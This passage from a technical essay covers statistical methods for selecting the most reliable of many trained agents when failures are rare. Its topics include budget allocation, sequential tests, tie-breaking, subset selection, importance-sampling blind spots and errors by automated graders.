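The 95% also depends on the threefold ratio. If the worse agent fails only 1.5 times as often, the five-failure rule keeps the better one 73% of the time. Garivier and Kaufmann prove a lower bound on the average number of runs needed by any procedure that guarantees at most 5% error for every pair of unequal rates. For the threefold pair, the bound is about 1.1 million runs in total, compared with 360,000 for the five-failure rule. The bound grows without limit as the two rates approach each other, so a team that doesn't care about small differences should use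 an indifference ratio instead of this guarantee.

### Unequal shares

With more than two candidates, the team can also keep them all in the test and give them different shares of the budget. In 2004, Glynn and Juneja derived the best shares using large deviations theory, which describes how quickly the probability of a rare error falls as data accumulate. If candidate *i* gets a fixed share *wᵢ* of *T* runs, the chance of a wrong choice falls roughly like e^(−*TH*), where *H* depends on the shares and on the candidates' true distributions. The best shares make *H* as large as possible.

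For rare failures, *H* has a simple form. Let candidate 1 be the best. The Chernoff argument used earlier for two agents with equal runs also works for unequal runs, and gives a rate for each rival *j*:

$$G_j = w_1p_1 + w_jp_j - (w_1+w_j)\,p_1^{\frac{w_1}{w_1+w_j}}\,p_j^{\frac{w_j}{w_1+w_j}}.$$

*H* is the smallest of these rates, because the rival most likely to be mistaken for the best dominates the error. When the runs are divided optimally, all the *Gⱼ* are equal. If they weren't, the team could raise *H* by moving runs from a rival that is easy to rule out to one that is harder to rule out.

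For the two agents whose failure rates differ threefold, the best split gives 55% of the runs to the worse agent, but this saves less than 1% of the runs needed under an equal split. *On the Complexity of Best Arm Identification in Multi-Armed Bandit Models* (2014) similarly finds that equal sampling is optimal or close to it for two candidates whose runs either succeed or fail.

With one best agent and 49 rivals that fail three times as often, the best agent should get nearly six times as many runs as each rival, because every rival is compared with it. This division would reduce the 71 million runs calculated earlier to about 51 million. For three agents that fail once in 110,000, 30,000 and 1,000 runs, the best shares are about 44%, 55% and 0.4% respectively. Dropping the worst agent after a few failures has nearly the same effect and needs no formula.

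The best shares depend on the failure rates, which the team doesn't know, and they are best only for large budgets. Cao and colleagues computed the best split for three candidates with normally distributed scores. With 500 samples, the best candidate should get 44% of them and the worst 17%, but with 20 samples, the best should get 10% and the worst 55%. Shi, Peng and Tuffin (2024), in *Series Expansion of Probability of Correct Selection for Improved Finite Budget Allocation*, point out that the large-deviation rate doesn't depend on the size of the budget or the number of rivals. If the best agent and each rival kept the same numbers of runs, the rate would be the same with one rival as with 49 identical ones. Half a million runs is a small budget for fifty agents when most of them haven't failed, so these shares are a poor guide in that case.

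### Track-and-Stop and rare events

Garivier and Kaufmann's Track-and-Stop procedure estimates the unknown failure rates as it goes. After each run, it calculates the best share of runs for each candidate under the current estimates, then tests the candidate furthest below its share. It stops when the data are sufficiently more likely under the current ranking than under any ranking with a different winner. As the permitted error goes to zero, its average number of runs approaches the theoretical minimum.

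Bhattacharjee and colleagues adapted Track-and-Stop to rare events. Recalculating the shares is slow when rewards can take many values, so they replaced the exact calculation with one that treats the number of rewards of each size as a Poisson count. They compared the two versions on four problems with three or five candidates and a permitted error of 1%. The Poisson version needed slightly more samples but was much faster, by a factor of nearly fifteen on one problem.

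Whether this is a good trade depends on how hard samples are to collect. On their hardest problem, the Poisson version cut the computing time from 152 seconds to 24, but used 16.9 million samples instead of 14.9 million. Showing an advertisement two million more times may cost little, but two million extra runs of the humanoid simulation would take about 55 CPU-days. A team testing agents like these should use the exact calculation, which is also much easier when every run scores 0 or 1.

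Advertisements have rare rewards, while agents have rare failures. The Poisson approximation works equally well for both, and the team can turn one problem into the other by giving each failure a reward of −1. But when all rewards are equal, the best advertisement produces the most events and the best agent produces the fewest, so the team gets the least data about the agent it most wants to know about.

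Their results on the best shares carry over less directly, because they assume that rarer rewards are proportionally larger, so that all candidates have similar average rewards. This assumption would fit agents whose rarer failures do more damage, but not a simple count of failures, where a candidate that fails a hundred times less often is a hundred times better.

### What goes wrong at zero

Any method that puts estimates into a formula has a problem when a candidate hasn't failed. For success-or-failure data, the usual estimate of the variance is *p̂*(1 − *p̂*), where *p̂* is the estimated failure rate. This is zero when *p̂* is zero, so the formula treats the candidate's failure rate as known exactly.

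Optimal computing budget allocation, the standard method that Cao and colleagues build on, gives the best-looking candidate *b* the share

$$w_b = \sigma_b\sqrt{\sum_{i \ne b} \frac{w_i^2}{\sigma_i^2}},$$

where *σᵢ* is the standard deviation of candidate *i*'s results. If *b* hasn't failed, its estimated *σ_b* is zero and it gets no more runs. If a rival hasn't failed, the formula divides by zero. The Poisson formula has the same fault. With *p*₁ set to zero, *Gⱼ* becomes *wⱼpⱼ*, so more runs of the best-looking candidate appear to be worthless.

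This can make a bad choice permanent. An agent that fails once in 1,000 runs has a 90% chance of completing its first 100 without failing. If the others have each failed once by then, the formula will send all further runs to them, and the first agent's estimated failure rate of zero will never be corrected. Garivier and Kaufmann warn that plug-in estimates can make a procedure abandon a candidate in this way, and they require a minimum number of runs for each.

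Their minimum number of runs per candidate grows roughly with the square root of the total, so after a million runs in total it is only about 1,000. That is enough for their proof but far too few for rare failures. Bhattacharjee and colleagues use a better scale, working in batches about as long as the average wait for the rarest reward. A team can use the rule of three to set its own minimum, such as 3,000 runs of every candidate to catch agents that fail once in 1,000 runs.

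Pseudo-counts are another remedy. The tester adds a few imaginary results to each candidate's record so that no estimate is exactly zero. With one imaginary failure and one imaginary success, the estimate is

$$\tilde{p} = \frac{\text{failures} + 1}{\text{runs} + 2}.$$

An agent with no failures in 100 runs then has an estimated failure rate of about 1%, and one with no failures in 10,000 runs has a rate of about 0.01%. The agent with 100 runs gets a small share of the runs at first, but if it keeps passing, its estimated failure rate falls and its share grows.

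Pseudo-counts are safer for dividing runs than for picking the winner. An agent with one failure in 50,000 runs gets an estimate of 1 in 25,000, which is better than the 1 in 10,000 for an agent with no failures in 10,000 runs. That order comes mostly from the imaginary failure added to each agent's count. If all the candidates have had the same number of runs, pseudo-counts can't change their order.

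### Testing everyone on the same situations

The team can also start every candidate from the same situations. This makes the comparison fairer, because no agent gets an easier batch than another. Let *q* be the probability that two agents both fail in a shared situation. For rare failures, the variance of the difference between their results on one situation is approximately

$$p_1 + p_2 - 2q.$$

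With separate situations, *q* is practically zero. Sharing therefore reduces the variance if the agents tend to fail in the same places.

Only situations where exactly one agent fails help to rank the two, because the difference between their failure counts doesn't change when both pass or both fail. Suppose again that one agent fails three times as often as the other, and that half of the better agent's failures occur where the worse one also fails. Without the shared failures, the worse agent fails five times as often as the better one, so the first failure by one agent alone identifies the worse agent 83% of the time instead of 75%. Failures by one agent alone are less frequent than failures overall, but by the Chernoff bound the team still needs 30% fewer runs.

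The saving depends on how much the situation determines the outcome. If each agent falls from a hard pose only once in 100 attempts, at random, they will hardly ever fall on the same attempt, and sharing poses will save almost nothing. In a simulator, the team can sometimes also give both agents the same random influences, a technique statisticians call common random numbers. This helps only if those influences affect both agents in similar ways.

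### Comparing robots and software agents

Snyder and colleagues developed STEP, a sequential test for comparing two robot policies when a person may have to spend time setting up each trial. The tester first chooses an acceptable chance of a false finding and a maximum number of trials. After each pair of trials, the tester uses the results so far to either conclude that one policy is better or continue. If the trials reach the maximum without enough evidence, the test ends without a decision.

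The tester can't get the same result by repeating an ordinary test after each trial, because each repeat is another chance to mistake luck for a real difference. STEP instead divides the permitted error equally among the possible stopping times. Before the trials begin, a computer works out which combinations of successes justify stopping at each point. It makes this set as large as possible while keeping the error within the limit for policies with equal success rates.

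In a towel-folding task, two versions of a policy succeeded in 56% and 92% of 50 trials each. STEP could have stopped after 19 to 23 trials of each, depending on the maximum number of trials chosen. Two other comparisons, 59% against 68% and 68% against 76%, remained undecided after 100 trials of each policy. Snyder and colleagues estimate that the maximum would have to be about 500 trials to resolve differences of this size.

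The most relevant case for rare failures is a simulated block-stacking task where one policy never succeeded in 500 trials and the other succeeded in 3%. STEP needed 225 trials of each policy, compared with 329 and 417 for two earlier sequential methods. Over three simulated tasks, STEP needed 392 trials per policy, compared with 554 and 578. The mathematics is the same if we swap success and failure, so STEP should do equally well comparing an agent that never fails with one that fails 3% of the time. But a 3% failure rate is about 3,000 times higher than the humanoid's, and Snyder and colleagues designed STEP for small numbers of trials.

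They suggest handling more candidates by comparing them in pairs and dividing the permitted error among the pairs. Fifty candidates make 1,225 pairs. To keep the total error at 5%, a one-sided test of each pair would need at least 15 failures by one candidate and none by the other, instead of five and none. This is a lot of extra testing for a team that needs only one good agent and doesn't need to prove the order of every pair.

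*Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (Srinivasan and Menzies, 2026) studies how to choose a software agent when each test costs money. It uses recorded results from public benchmarks to simulate which agent a team would have chosen after paying for only some of the tests. One software repair benchmark had results for 34 agents on the same 48 tasks, and running all of those tests would have cost about \$5,400.

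Sequential halving can be adapted to give each remaining agent an equal amount of money rather than an equal number of tests. The target in one study was to pick, 80% of the time, an affordable agent whose accuracy in the full evaluation was statistically indistinguishable from that of the best affordable agent. The adapted method reached this target after spending \$354, or 6.6% of the cost of the full evaluation, while testing all the agents on randomly chosen tasks took \$756.

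That target is easy to meet when the benchmark can't separate agents statistically. The most accurate agent cost \$171 to run on all 48 tasks, and a \$34 agent solved seven fewer, but the difference was not statistically significant. Even before correcting for the number of comparisons, significance requires at least the six-to-none split described earlier, counted over tasks that only one of the two agents solved. On another benchmark, no two agents differed significantly, so any affordable choice counted as a success. On the repair benchmark, halving with a quarter of the full budget picked the most accurate affordable agent 60.5% of the time, though its average pick was only 1.4 percentage points worse than that agent.

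The low cost also depended on knowing the price of each test in advance. Halving was cheapest or tied for cheapest on all seven benchmarks when prices were known, but cheapest on only four when they were not. At very small budgets, it could even drop agents without testing them. The agents in these benchmarks also fail often, so a few tests can expose a bad one. If failures were rare, the early rounds would mostly produce ties.

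### Looking for one agent's failures

*Risk-Aware Adaptive Evaluation* (Maji and Ghose Chowdhury, 2026) addresses a different problem, dividing a test budget to find as many serious failures as possible in a single airline customer-service agent. The data were 824 recorded trials in 70 scenarios, and 24 of the scenarios never produced a failure. The method starts with pseudo-counts for each scenario, adjusts them using features such as whether a payment is involved, and favours scenarios where failures seem likely and severe. With 50 trials, it found 86% of the severity-weighted failures that a perfect choice of trials would have found, compared with 25% for equal division.

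Concentrating runs on the scenarios where an agent fails most often is useful for repairing that agent but can mislead a team choosing between agents. If the team treated its candidates like these scenarios, it would use most of its runs on the worst candidates, because they fail most often. If it applied the method to each candidate separately, the candidates would face different mixtures of scenarios, and the team would have to reweight the results, as in importance sampling, before ranking the candidates.

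## Choosing among agents that have not failed

When a team has spent its budget and several candidates have no failures, the results don't determine which one the lowest-estimate rule returns. In a program, the choice often depends on the order of a list. The standard functions for finding a minimum in Python and in NumPy, its main numerical library, return the first of any equal values. If fifty checkpoints are in training order and 36 have no failures, as in the DeepMind experiment, the program will return one of the first fifteen.

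Choosing at random among the tied agents removes this dependence on order, and the expected failure rate is then the mean of their failure rates. Suppose three tied agents have robustness of 10,000, 100,000 and 1,000,000. Their failure rates are 10, 1 and 0.1 per 100,000 runs, so the mean is 3.7 per 100,000, or one failure per 27,000 runs. Averaging the three robustness figures instead gives 370,000, which is nearly fourteen times too high because the best agent contributes 90% of that average, even though the worst agent accounts for 90% of the expected failures. Uesato and colleagues therefore average the failure rates and then take the inverse.

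The team could also use the three agents in rotation. The expected number of failures is the same, but the team no longer risks relying entirely on the worst agent, and failures in use will eventually show which one that is. Rotation makes sense only if the team can tolerate those failures.

### Candidates with different numbers of runs

Suppose agent K had no failures in 10,000 runs, L had none in 1,000, and M failed once in 20,000. The table shows each agent's score under four methods, in failures per 100,000 runs.

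| Score | K | L | M | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures divided by runs | 0 | 0 | 5 | K and L |
| Average under a Jeffreys prior | 5.0 | 50 | 7.5 | K |
| 95% upper limit | 30 | 300 | 24 | M |
| Average under a prior based on similar agents | 2.0 | 10.5 | 2.6 | K |

Dividing failures by runs gives an agent that has not failed an estimated failure rate of zero, however few runs it has had. A bad agent is therefore most likely to be chosen when it has been tested very little.

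A prior describes how likely each failure rate seemed before the test. The Jeffreys prior, a common default, amounts to adding half an imaginary failure and half an imaginary success to each record. K's average is therefore 0.5/10,001, and M's is 1.5/20,001. If the prior is right, choosing the agent with the lowest average minimizes the expected failure rate. But the Jeffreys prior gives a 50% chance that an agent fails more than half the time and only a 0.6% chance that it fails less than once in 10,000 runs, which few teams believe about agents they have trained to be reliable.

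The choice between K and M depends on this assumption. If we add *a* imaginary failures to each record, K has the lower score when *a* is below 1, and M has the lower score when *a* is above 1. At *a* = 1, the pseudo-count used earlier for dividing runs, their scores are practically equal. M's single failure is weak evidence against it anyway. If K and M were equally reliable, a single failure would come from M two times out of three, because M had twice as many runs.

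Choosing the lowest upper limit means judging each agent by the worst failure rate that its results leave plausible. This rule selects M because its longer test rules out more of the high rates, although K has the lower limit at confidence levels below about 72%. The rule suits a team that must show that its agent meets an absolute limit, but it favors agents with longer tests too much for a team that wants to minimize expected failures.

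The prior in the last row is the mixture of weak, middling and strong agents in the invented set of fifty. In practice, a team would have to estimate such a mixture from all its candidates' results, an approach called empirical Bayes. *Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* (2025) credits Gupta and Liang with using it in 1989 to select the best of several populations scored as success or failure. The last row's score is the most sensible of the four if the candidates resemble each other, and it puts K only slightly ahead of M.

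L has not failed, but it does badly on every score that accounts for test length. If the team can do another 9,000 runs, it should use them to test L.

### Why a shared prior cannot break an even tie

None of these scores helps when the tied agents have had the same number of runs. If an agent has no failures in *n* runs, the updated distribution of its failure rate is proportional to

$$\pi(p)\,(1-p)^n,$$

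where π is the prior. Two agents with the same prior and the same *n* have the same updated distribution, so they also have the same average, upper limit and every other score calculated from it. Changing the prior changes both agents' scores equally.

To separate agents that have not failed, the team needs information about how they differ. In the invented set, choosing at random among the agents with no failures in 10,000 runs gives about 20 failures per million runs in use. A tie-breaker that always picked a strong agent would reduce this to 9, while one that always picked a middling agent would raise it to 33.

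### Near misses

Near misses are the most direct kind of secondary evidence. The simulated humanoid falls when its head drops below 0.7 metres, so a tester might count a drop below 0.9 metres as a near miss. Suppose two agents have each completed 10,000 runs without falling, but one had 60 near misses and the other had 20. A difference that large is very unlikely to be due to chance.

Whether it shows a difference in reliability depends on how often a near miss becomes a fall. Since every fall passes through 0.9 metres first,

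$$p = m \times c,$$

where *m* is the share of runs with a near miss and *c* is the share of those runs that end in a fall. Ranking agents by *m* alone assumes that *c* is similar for all of them. An agent that has learned to crouch when it loses its balance may have many near misses and hardly ever fall.

In a simulator, the team can measure *c* by saving the simulator's state whenever the head first drops below 0.9 metres, then restarting the agent many times from each saved state. If one near miss in 180 leads to a fall, the agent with 60 near misses has a failure rate of 0.006/180, or 1 in 30,000. Restarting it 50 times from each of the 60 states would produce about 17 falls, while 3,000 fresh runs would probably produce none. Multiplying the measured *c* by *m* estimates the failure rate itself, so the team no longer has to rely on secondary evidence.

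This works only if enough randomness remains after the saved moment for the restarts to differ from one another. The 17 falls are also weaker evidence than 17 independent falls, because most of them may come from two or three of the saved states.

Rare-event specialists call this approach splitting, and subset simulation is a related technique. Uesato and colleagues didn't compare their method with subset simulation because subset simulation needs a continuous score, and they scored runs only as failure or no failure. The humanoid's head height could serve as a continuous score.

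### What progress scores can separate

A progress score gives partial credit for an unfinished task. *Beyond Binary Success* (Snyder, Badithela and colleagues, 2026) tested whether such scores make it quicker to compare robot policies. It points out that a policy completing 90% of a task is better than one that never moves, although both have a success rate of zero.

Their test keeps a running measure of the evidence that one policy is better than another. The measure starts at 1, and after each pair of runs the tester multiplies it by

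$$1 + \xi\,(r_1 - r_0),$$

where *r*₁ and *r*₀ are the two policies' scores between 0 and 1, and ξ is a number between 0 and 1 chosen before that pair of runs. If policy 1 is no better on average, the expected multiplier is at most 1. A result called Ville's inequality then limits the chance that the measure ever reaches 20 to 5%, so the tester can stop and declare policy 1 better as soon as it does.

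If the two scores are equal, the multiplier is 1 and the evidence doesn't change. If the score is only success or failure, the largest multiplier is 2. Reaching 20 therefore takes at least five runs in which only the other policy fails. The earlier coin-toss calculation also required a five-to-none split.

The table compares this test, which uses progress scores, with STEP, the sequential test described earlier, which uses success or failure. The first two rows compare a pretrained and fine-tuned policy with policies trained from scratch for single tasks. The last row compares four policies using data from RoboArena, a project that collects real-world robot tests from many places.

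| Comparison | Runs with progress scores | Runs with success or failure | Maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five simulated tasks | 598 | 1,280 | 2,000 |
| Five tasks on real robots | 286 | 376 | 500 |
| Four RoboArena policies | 1,419 | 1,979 | 2,564 |

In simulation, the comparisons took 598 runs with progress scores, and 400 of those went to one task where neither progress scores nor success-or-failure scores led to a decision. The other four tasks took 198 runs with progress scores and 880 with success-or-failure scores. On real robots, the comparisons on two tasks reached a decision only with progress scores. On RoboArena, progress scores separated all four policies, while success-or-failure scores left two of them tied.

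The gain comes from the progress scores rather than the new test. When Snyder and colleagues gave the test only successes and failures, it needed 1,488 simulated runs. Progress scores vary less from run to run. A score *r* between 0 and 1 satisfies *r*² ≤ *r*, so if its mean is μ, its variance is at most μ(1 − μ), the variance of a success-or-failure score with the same mean.

However, the test compares mean progress, and the policy with the higher mean can also have the higher failure rate. A policy that always stops 90% of the way through the task has a mean of 0.9 but never succeeds. A policy that finishes the task in 80% of attempts and makes no progress in the rest has a mean of 0.8 and a failure rate of 20%.

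Progress scores also don't break ties between agents with zero failures. They separate policies that fail in different ways, but agents that have finished every task all have perfect scores on every run.

One of the paper's simulated comparisons comes close to this situation. Two agents, trained with the reinforcement learning algorithms SAC and TD3, balanced a pole and earned a point for every step it stayed up, to a maximum of 1,000. Over 1,000 runs, SAC averaged 1,000.0 points and TD3 averaged 998.6. Snyder and colleagues describe both as earning the maximum, and their test couldn't separate them. But TD3's average means it must have dropped the pole at least twice. If each drop cost about half the points, there were about three. Three failures to none would be a hint that SAC is more reliable, but the average scores differ by only 0.14%.

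A score can separate agents that have not failed only if it varies among successful runs. Snyder and colleagues suggest continuous measures such as smoothness and stability, which their test can also compare. They did not test whether smoother robots fail less often, though that may well be true.

### Average performance, harder situations and similar agents

Average reward is a poor tie-breaker, although it is usually available without extra testing. The tied agents haven't failed, so differences in their average reward come entirely from ordinary behaviour. Uesato and colleagues rewarded their driving agents in proportion to speed along the track, so breaking a tie by reward would favour the fastest car. Even over a very long test, failures would barely affect the average. If an agent lost its whole reward for any run in which it failed, failing once in 30,000 runs instead of once in 100,000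 would lower its average by about 0.002%.

Harder situations produce failures sooner. If they are part of the stated distribution, the team can reweight the results by importance sampling to estimate the failure rate under that distribution. Uesato and colleagues suggest running direct and guided tests in parallel, then using the direct estimate if the direct tests find at least several failures and the guided estimate otherwise. This takes at most twice as many runs as direct sampling alone. The team would use the guided estimates to compare agents that had no failures under direct sampling.

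If the harder situations lie outside the stated distribution, the results can't be reweighted and are only secondary evidence, though they can still be relevant. Uesato and colleagues trained their driving agents on tracks with sharper turns than those in the test distribution, and this cut the failure rate on the test distribution about twentyfold. But the agent with the fewest crashes on sharp turns may not have the fewest on ordinary ones, especially if the candidates were trained differently.

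Results from similar agents can help too. Suppose that, in the invented set, neighbouring checkpoints are always equally reliable. A checkpoint with no failures in 10,000 runs has a 56% chance of being strong, judged on its own record. If its two neighbours also have no failures, the chance rises to 67%. If one neighbour has failed once, it falls to 36%. Real neighbours are less alike, so the true effect would be smaller. The team can check whether neighbouring checkpoints tend to have similar failure counts.

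The failure predictor from the DeepMind experiment might seem to offer a shortcut, because it takes training progress as an input. A tester could average its predictions for each checkpoint and choose the lowest. Uesato and colleagues explain why this is unreliable with a simplified case in which the probability of failure is

$$f_*(x, \theta) = g_*(x)\,h_*(\theta),$$

where *x* is the starting situation and θ describes the agent. From weak agents' failures, the predictor can learn *g*, which situations are hard, but not *h* for a strong agent. An error in *h* cancels when the predictor is choosing tests, but *h* is the only part of the formula that ranks the agents.

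### Checking a tie-breaker

Before using a secondary measure, the team should check whether it predicts the failure rate among agents that have failed. The simplest check is the rank correlation between the two. With 14 agents that failed, as in the DeepMind experiment, the correlation must be at least about 0.46 to be significant at the usual one-sided 5% level.

The measure should come only from runs that didn't end in failure. Every fall includes a near miss, so counting near misses in all runs would produce a correlation even if near misses in successful runs were unrelated to failure. The team should also choose the measure before looking at the correlations. If it tries ten independent, useless measures, there is a 40% chance that at least one will pass.

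A bigger problem is that the agents that have failed are mostly weak. In the invented set, about 17 agents fail during 10,000 runs each, and ten of them are weak. A measure could pass the check just by distinguishing weak agents from the rest, which the failure counts already do. It might still not distinguish middling agents from strong ones, which are the agents tied at zero failures.

A better check is to split the tied agents into two halves according to the measure, run them all for longer, and compare the total failures in each half. Suppose the halves average 1 and 3 failures per 110,000 runs. By the earlier calculation, the team needs about 333,000 runs of each half to rank them correctly 95% of the time. With 36 tied agents, that is about 18,500 runs per agent, or 670,000 in total. Ranking just two agents with those failure rates would take the same total number of runs.

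This still takes more than the original half a million runs, so it makes sense mainly for a team that expects to use the measure again. If the measure separates the agents less well, the halves will be more alike and the check will take longer.

### Reporting a set of candidates

If no secondary measure passes, the team can report several candidates instead of naming a winner. Shanti Gupta introduced a formal version of this, subset selection, in 1956. *On Multiple Decision (Subset Selection) Procedures* (Gupta and Panchapakesan, 1971) defines its goal as selecting a subset that includes the best candidate with at least a chosen probability *P\**, whatever the true values are. The subset should also be as small as possible.

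Subset selection suits a team that has already spent its budget. Unlike the tables in *Selecting the Best One of Several Binomial Populations*, it doesn't require a minimum lead for the best candidate. The subset is larger when the data are too weak to separate the candidates.

A subset with a 95% guarantee of containing the best agent must include some agents that have failed, as well as those tied with no failures. An agent that fails once in 110,000 runs on average has a 9% chance of failing at least once in 10,000 runs, so the best agent may be among those that have failed.

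Gupta and Sobel's 1960 rule for success-or-failure data keeps every agent whose number of failures is within *d* of the lowest. But *d* must be large enough for every possible failure rate. For two agents, the worst case is a failure rate of one half, where chance differences are largest. With 10,000 runs each and *P\** = 95%, *d* is about 116. The rule would keep an agent with 100 failures alongside one with none, which makes it useless when failures are rare.

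Gupta and Nagel's later rule avoids this by basing the cutoff on the total number of failures. When an agent's count is exactly at the cutoff, the rule keeps the agent with a set probability. If no agent has failed, that probability is *P\** for each one, so when *P\** is 95%, each agent has a 5% chance of being dropped at random. This gives exactly the promised probability when all the agents are equally reliable, but a team would do better to keep them all.

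Gupta, Leong and Wong (1978), in *On Subset Selection Procedures for Poisson Populations*, give a rule for finding the lowest rate of a rare event when every candidate has had the same amount of testing. It keeps agent *i* if its number of failures *Xᵢ* satisfies

$$X_i \le c \cdot \min_j X_j + c.$$

For five agents, *c* = 4 gives a guarantee of about 96%. If the lowest count is zero, the rule keeps every agent with up to four failures and drops the rest.

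The guarantee still makes the subset large. If the best of five agents has 1.8 expected failures and each of the others has 6, the rule with *c* = 4 keeps 4.3 of the five on average, according to the tables of Gupta and colleagues. For fifty agents, a 95% guarantee requires *c* to be about 7. In the invented set, after 10,000 runs each (half a million in total), the rule would keep about 42 of the fifty agents, made up of all forty middling and strong ones and about two of the ten weak ones.

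*Near Optimal Inference for the Best-Performing Algorithm* applies subset selection to comparing algorithms. It defines the best algorithm as the one most likely to win on a future dataset, so it uses counts of wins as data. If agents hardly ever fail, most runs have no winner, so this approach doesn't resolve the tie either.

### When cost or capability can decide

Subset selection doesn't make it safe for a team to pick the cheapest or most capable agent from the selected set. It ensures only that the set probably contains the most reliable agent, and other members may be much worse, like the two weak agents among the 42. Gupta and Sobel's *On Selecting a Subset Which Contains All Populations Better Than a Standard* studies how to select a set that contains every candidate better than a standard, including the case where the standard is a failure probability. Such a set can also contain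 candidates worse than the standard.

The team needs assurance that every agent it might choose is good enough. The rule of three covers only one agent. With fifty candidates, a bad agent has more chances to get through by luck, so the limit has to be higher than 3/*n*. An agent with a failure rate of 6.9/*n* has a 0.1% chance of no failures in *n* runs, so the chance that any of the fifty has a higher rate and still doesn't fail is at most 5%. After 10,000 runs each, the team can therefore treat every agent with no failures as failing less than once in about 1,450 runs. If that is reliable enough for the job, the team can choose among them by cost or capability.

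Otherwise, the team has to weigh the agents' prices against the cost of their failures. In the invented set, a perfect choice among the tied agents would prevent about 11 more failures per million runs than a random choice. If each failure costs \$100, preventing them saves about \$1,100, while an agent that is one cent cheaper per run saves \$10,000, so the team should take the cheaper agent. If each failure costs \$10,000, the perfect choice is worth about \$110,000 per million runs, and saving one cent per run no longer justifies ignoring reliability.

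## How estimation error affects the choice and the figure reported for it

An agent can have the lowest estimated failure rate because it is reliable, because the test missed some of its failures, or because it happened to fail less often than usual during the test. The more candidates there are, the more likely it is that at least one has an estimate that is too low. This can lead the team to pick the wrong agent. Even when the pick is good, the agent's true failure rate is usually higher than its estimate.

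### Failures the test never reaches

Suppose agent A fails once in 10,000 runs and a guided test estimates this rate well. Agent B fails twice in 10,000 runs, but 90% of its failures come from situations that the failure predictor wrongly rates as safe. Importance sampling draws its tests from a proposal distribution, which produces one of these situations only once in 100,000 tests.

If each agent gets 1,000 guided tests, there is a 99% chance that B never faces one of these situations. Its estimate then reflects only the other 10% of its failures and is near 2 in 100,000, a fifth of A's, so the team picks B even though it fails twice as often as A.

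This happens even though the estimator is unbiased. Suppose B always fails in the missed situations. They then make up 1.8 in 10,000 of the stated distribution, so the proposal draws them 18 times too rarely and each failure there has a weight of 18. One such failure in 1,000 tests raises B's estimate to about 1.8%, ninety times its true rate. Averaged over the two outcomes, the estimate is correct:

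$$0.99 \times 0.00002 + 0.01 \times 0.01802 \approx 0.0002.$$

The estimate is right on average because a huge overestimate 1% of the time balances an underestimate the other 99% of the time. But the team runs the test only once, so it will most likely get the underestimate.

Adding good candidates doesn't help. With 49 agents like A and one like B, B is still chosen about 99% of the time, so a single blind spot can determine which agent is chosen.

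Uesato and colleagues acknowledge that if the predictor underrates the risk in some situations, a limited number of tests will often underestimate the failure rate. They expect their predictor to overestimate risk instead, especially for unfamiliar poses, but overestimating risk in general does not prevent this problem if the predictor still underrates some situations relative to others.

The accuracy of their guided estimates is better evidence. The reference value for the humanoid agent came from 20 million separate direct runs, and the guided estimates were usually within a factor of three of it. The predictor therefore can't have missed nearly all of that agent's failures, the way it does for B. It could still have missed half of them, since an estimate that is half the true value is within a factor of three. The result also doesn't show that the predictor worked equally well for all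 fifty agents in the selection experiment.

### Few failures and heavy weights

An estimate deserves suspicion if it comes from only a few failures, or if one failure has most of the total weight. A tester can check for both by calculating the effective number of failures from their weights *w*:

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{\left(\sum w\right)^2}{\sum w^2}.$$

Suppose B has 40 failures with a weight of 0.0005 each, which produce its usual estimate of 2 in 100,000. Because the weights are equal, the effective number of failures is 40. If one more failure then occurs with a weight of 18, the effective number drops to 1.

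Deleting that failure as an outlier would be a mistake, because it is the only evidence of B's main fault. Without it, the estimate would go back to 2 in 100,000.

These warning signs appear only if the test includes at least one of the heavy failures. In the other 99% of cases, B has 40 failures of similar weight and an apparent standard error of 16%, so nothing looks wrong. Another common check is whether the weights of all the runs, including those without failures, average about 1. The situations missing from B's test lower that average by only 0.018%, too little to notice.

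### Adding direct runs

The usual precaution against heavy weights, drawing a tenth of the tests from the stated distribution, helps only a little here. It raises the average number of times the missed situations appear in 100,000 tests from 1 to 2.7, so 1,000 tests still have a 97% chance of missing them entirely. With 100,000 tests, the precaution raises the chance of finding at least one from 63% to 93%.

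Running direct and guided tests in parallel, as Uesato and colleagues suggest, doesn't help here either. Direct testing of B has an 82% chance of finding no failures in 1,000 runs, so the team would almost certainly rely on the guided estimate and choose B. The proposal limits how many runs are wasted when the predictor is poor, but it wasn't designed to detect missed failures.

The team can detect such errors by running the agent directly and comparing the number of failures with what the guided estimate predicts. If B's estimated rate of 2 failures in 100,000 were correct, 30,000 direct runs would average 0.6 failures and would produce three or more only 2% of the time. At B's true rate of 20 in 100,000, they would average six failures and produce three or more 94% of the time. Checking fifty agents this way would take 1.5 million runs, but the team only needs to check the agent it is about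 to choose.

### When the grader makes mistakes

So far, every run has had the correct score. For language models, the grader is often another model, and it can make mistakes. If it flags a share *f* of good runs as failures and misses a share *m* of real failures, the measured failure rate is

$$p_{\text{measured}} = (1-m)\,p + f\,(1-p).$$

Suppose two agents fail 1 and 3 times in 10,000 runs, and the grader catches every failure but also flags one good run in 1,000. The measured rates are then about 11 and 13 per 10,000, so the second agent's rate appears only 18% higher than the first's when it is actually three times as high. By the Chernoff bound used earlier for two agents, ranking them with a 5% chance of error takes about 56,000 runs each with a perfect grader and 360,000 with this one. A team that applied an indifference ratio of 1.5 to the measured rates would conclude that the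 agents were equally good.

False alarms also make ties rarer without making the results more informative.

| Result after 10,000 runs each | Perfect grader | One false alarm per 1,000 good runs |
|---|---|---|
| Better agent has fewer recorded failures | 77% | 62% |
| Tie | 13% | 8% |
| Worse agent has fewer recorded failures | 9% | 30% |

Most of the failures the faulty grader records, about a dozen per agent, are false alarms. The test therefore has less useful data than it appears to, and with this grader the worse agent comes out ahead three times as often.

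If the team knows the false-alarm rate, it can subtract it from both measured rates. This corrects the estimates on average, but the noise remains, and the correction works only if the false-alarm rate is the same for both agents. Suppose the better agent's writing triggers 1.3 false alarms per 1,000 runs and the worse agent's triggers 1.0. The measured rates are then 1.4 and 1.3 per 1,000, which puts the agents in the wrong order, and more runs would only make the team more confident in that order.

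Missed failures do less harm if the grader misses the same share *m* for every agent. The ratio between the measured failure rates then stays the same, though the test needs 1/(1 − *m*) times as many runs. If two agents have true failure rates of 1 and 3 per 10,000, and the grader catches 80% of the better agent's failures but only 20% of the worse agent's, the measured rates are 0.8 and 0.6 per 10,000, and the worse agent is chosen. Agents whose failures are hard to recognise therefore have an advantage, as do agents whose failures occur in situations the predictor underrates.

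The easiest way to deal with false alarms is to have a person review every flagged run. In 56,000 runs of each agent, the grader would flag about 134 runs in total. If the reviewer removes all the false alarms, the team avoids about 600,000 extra runs.

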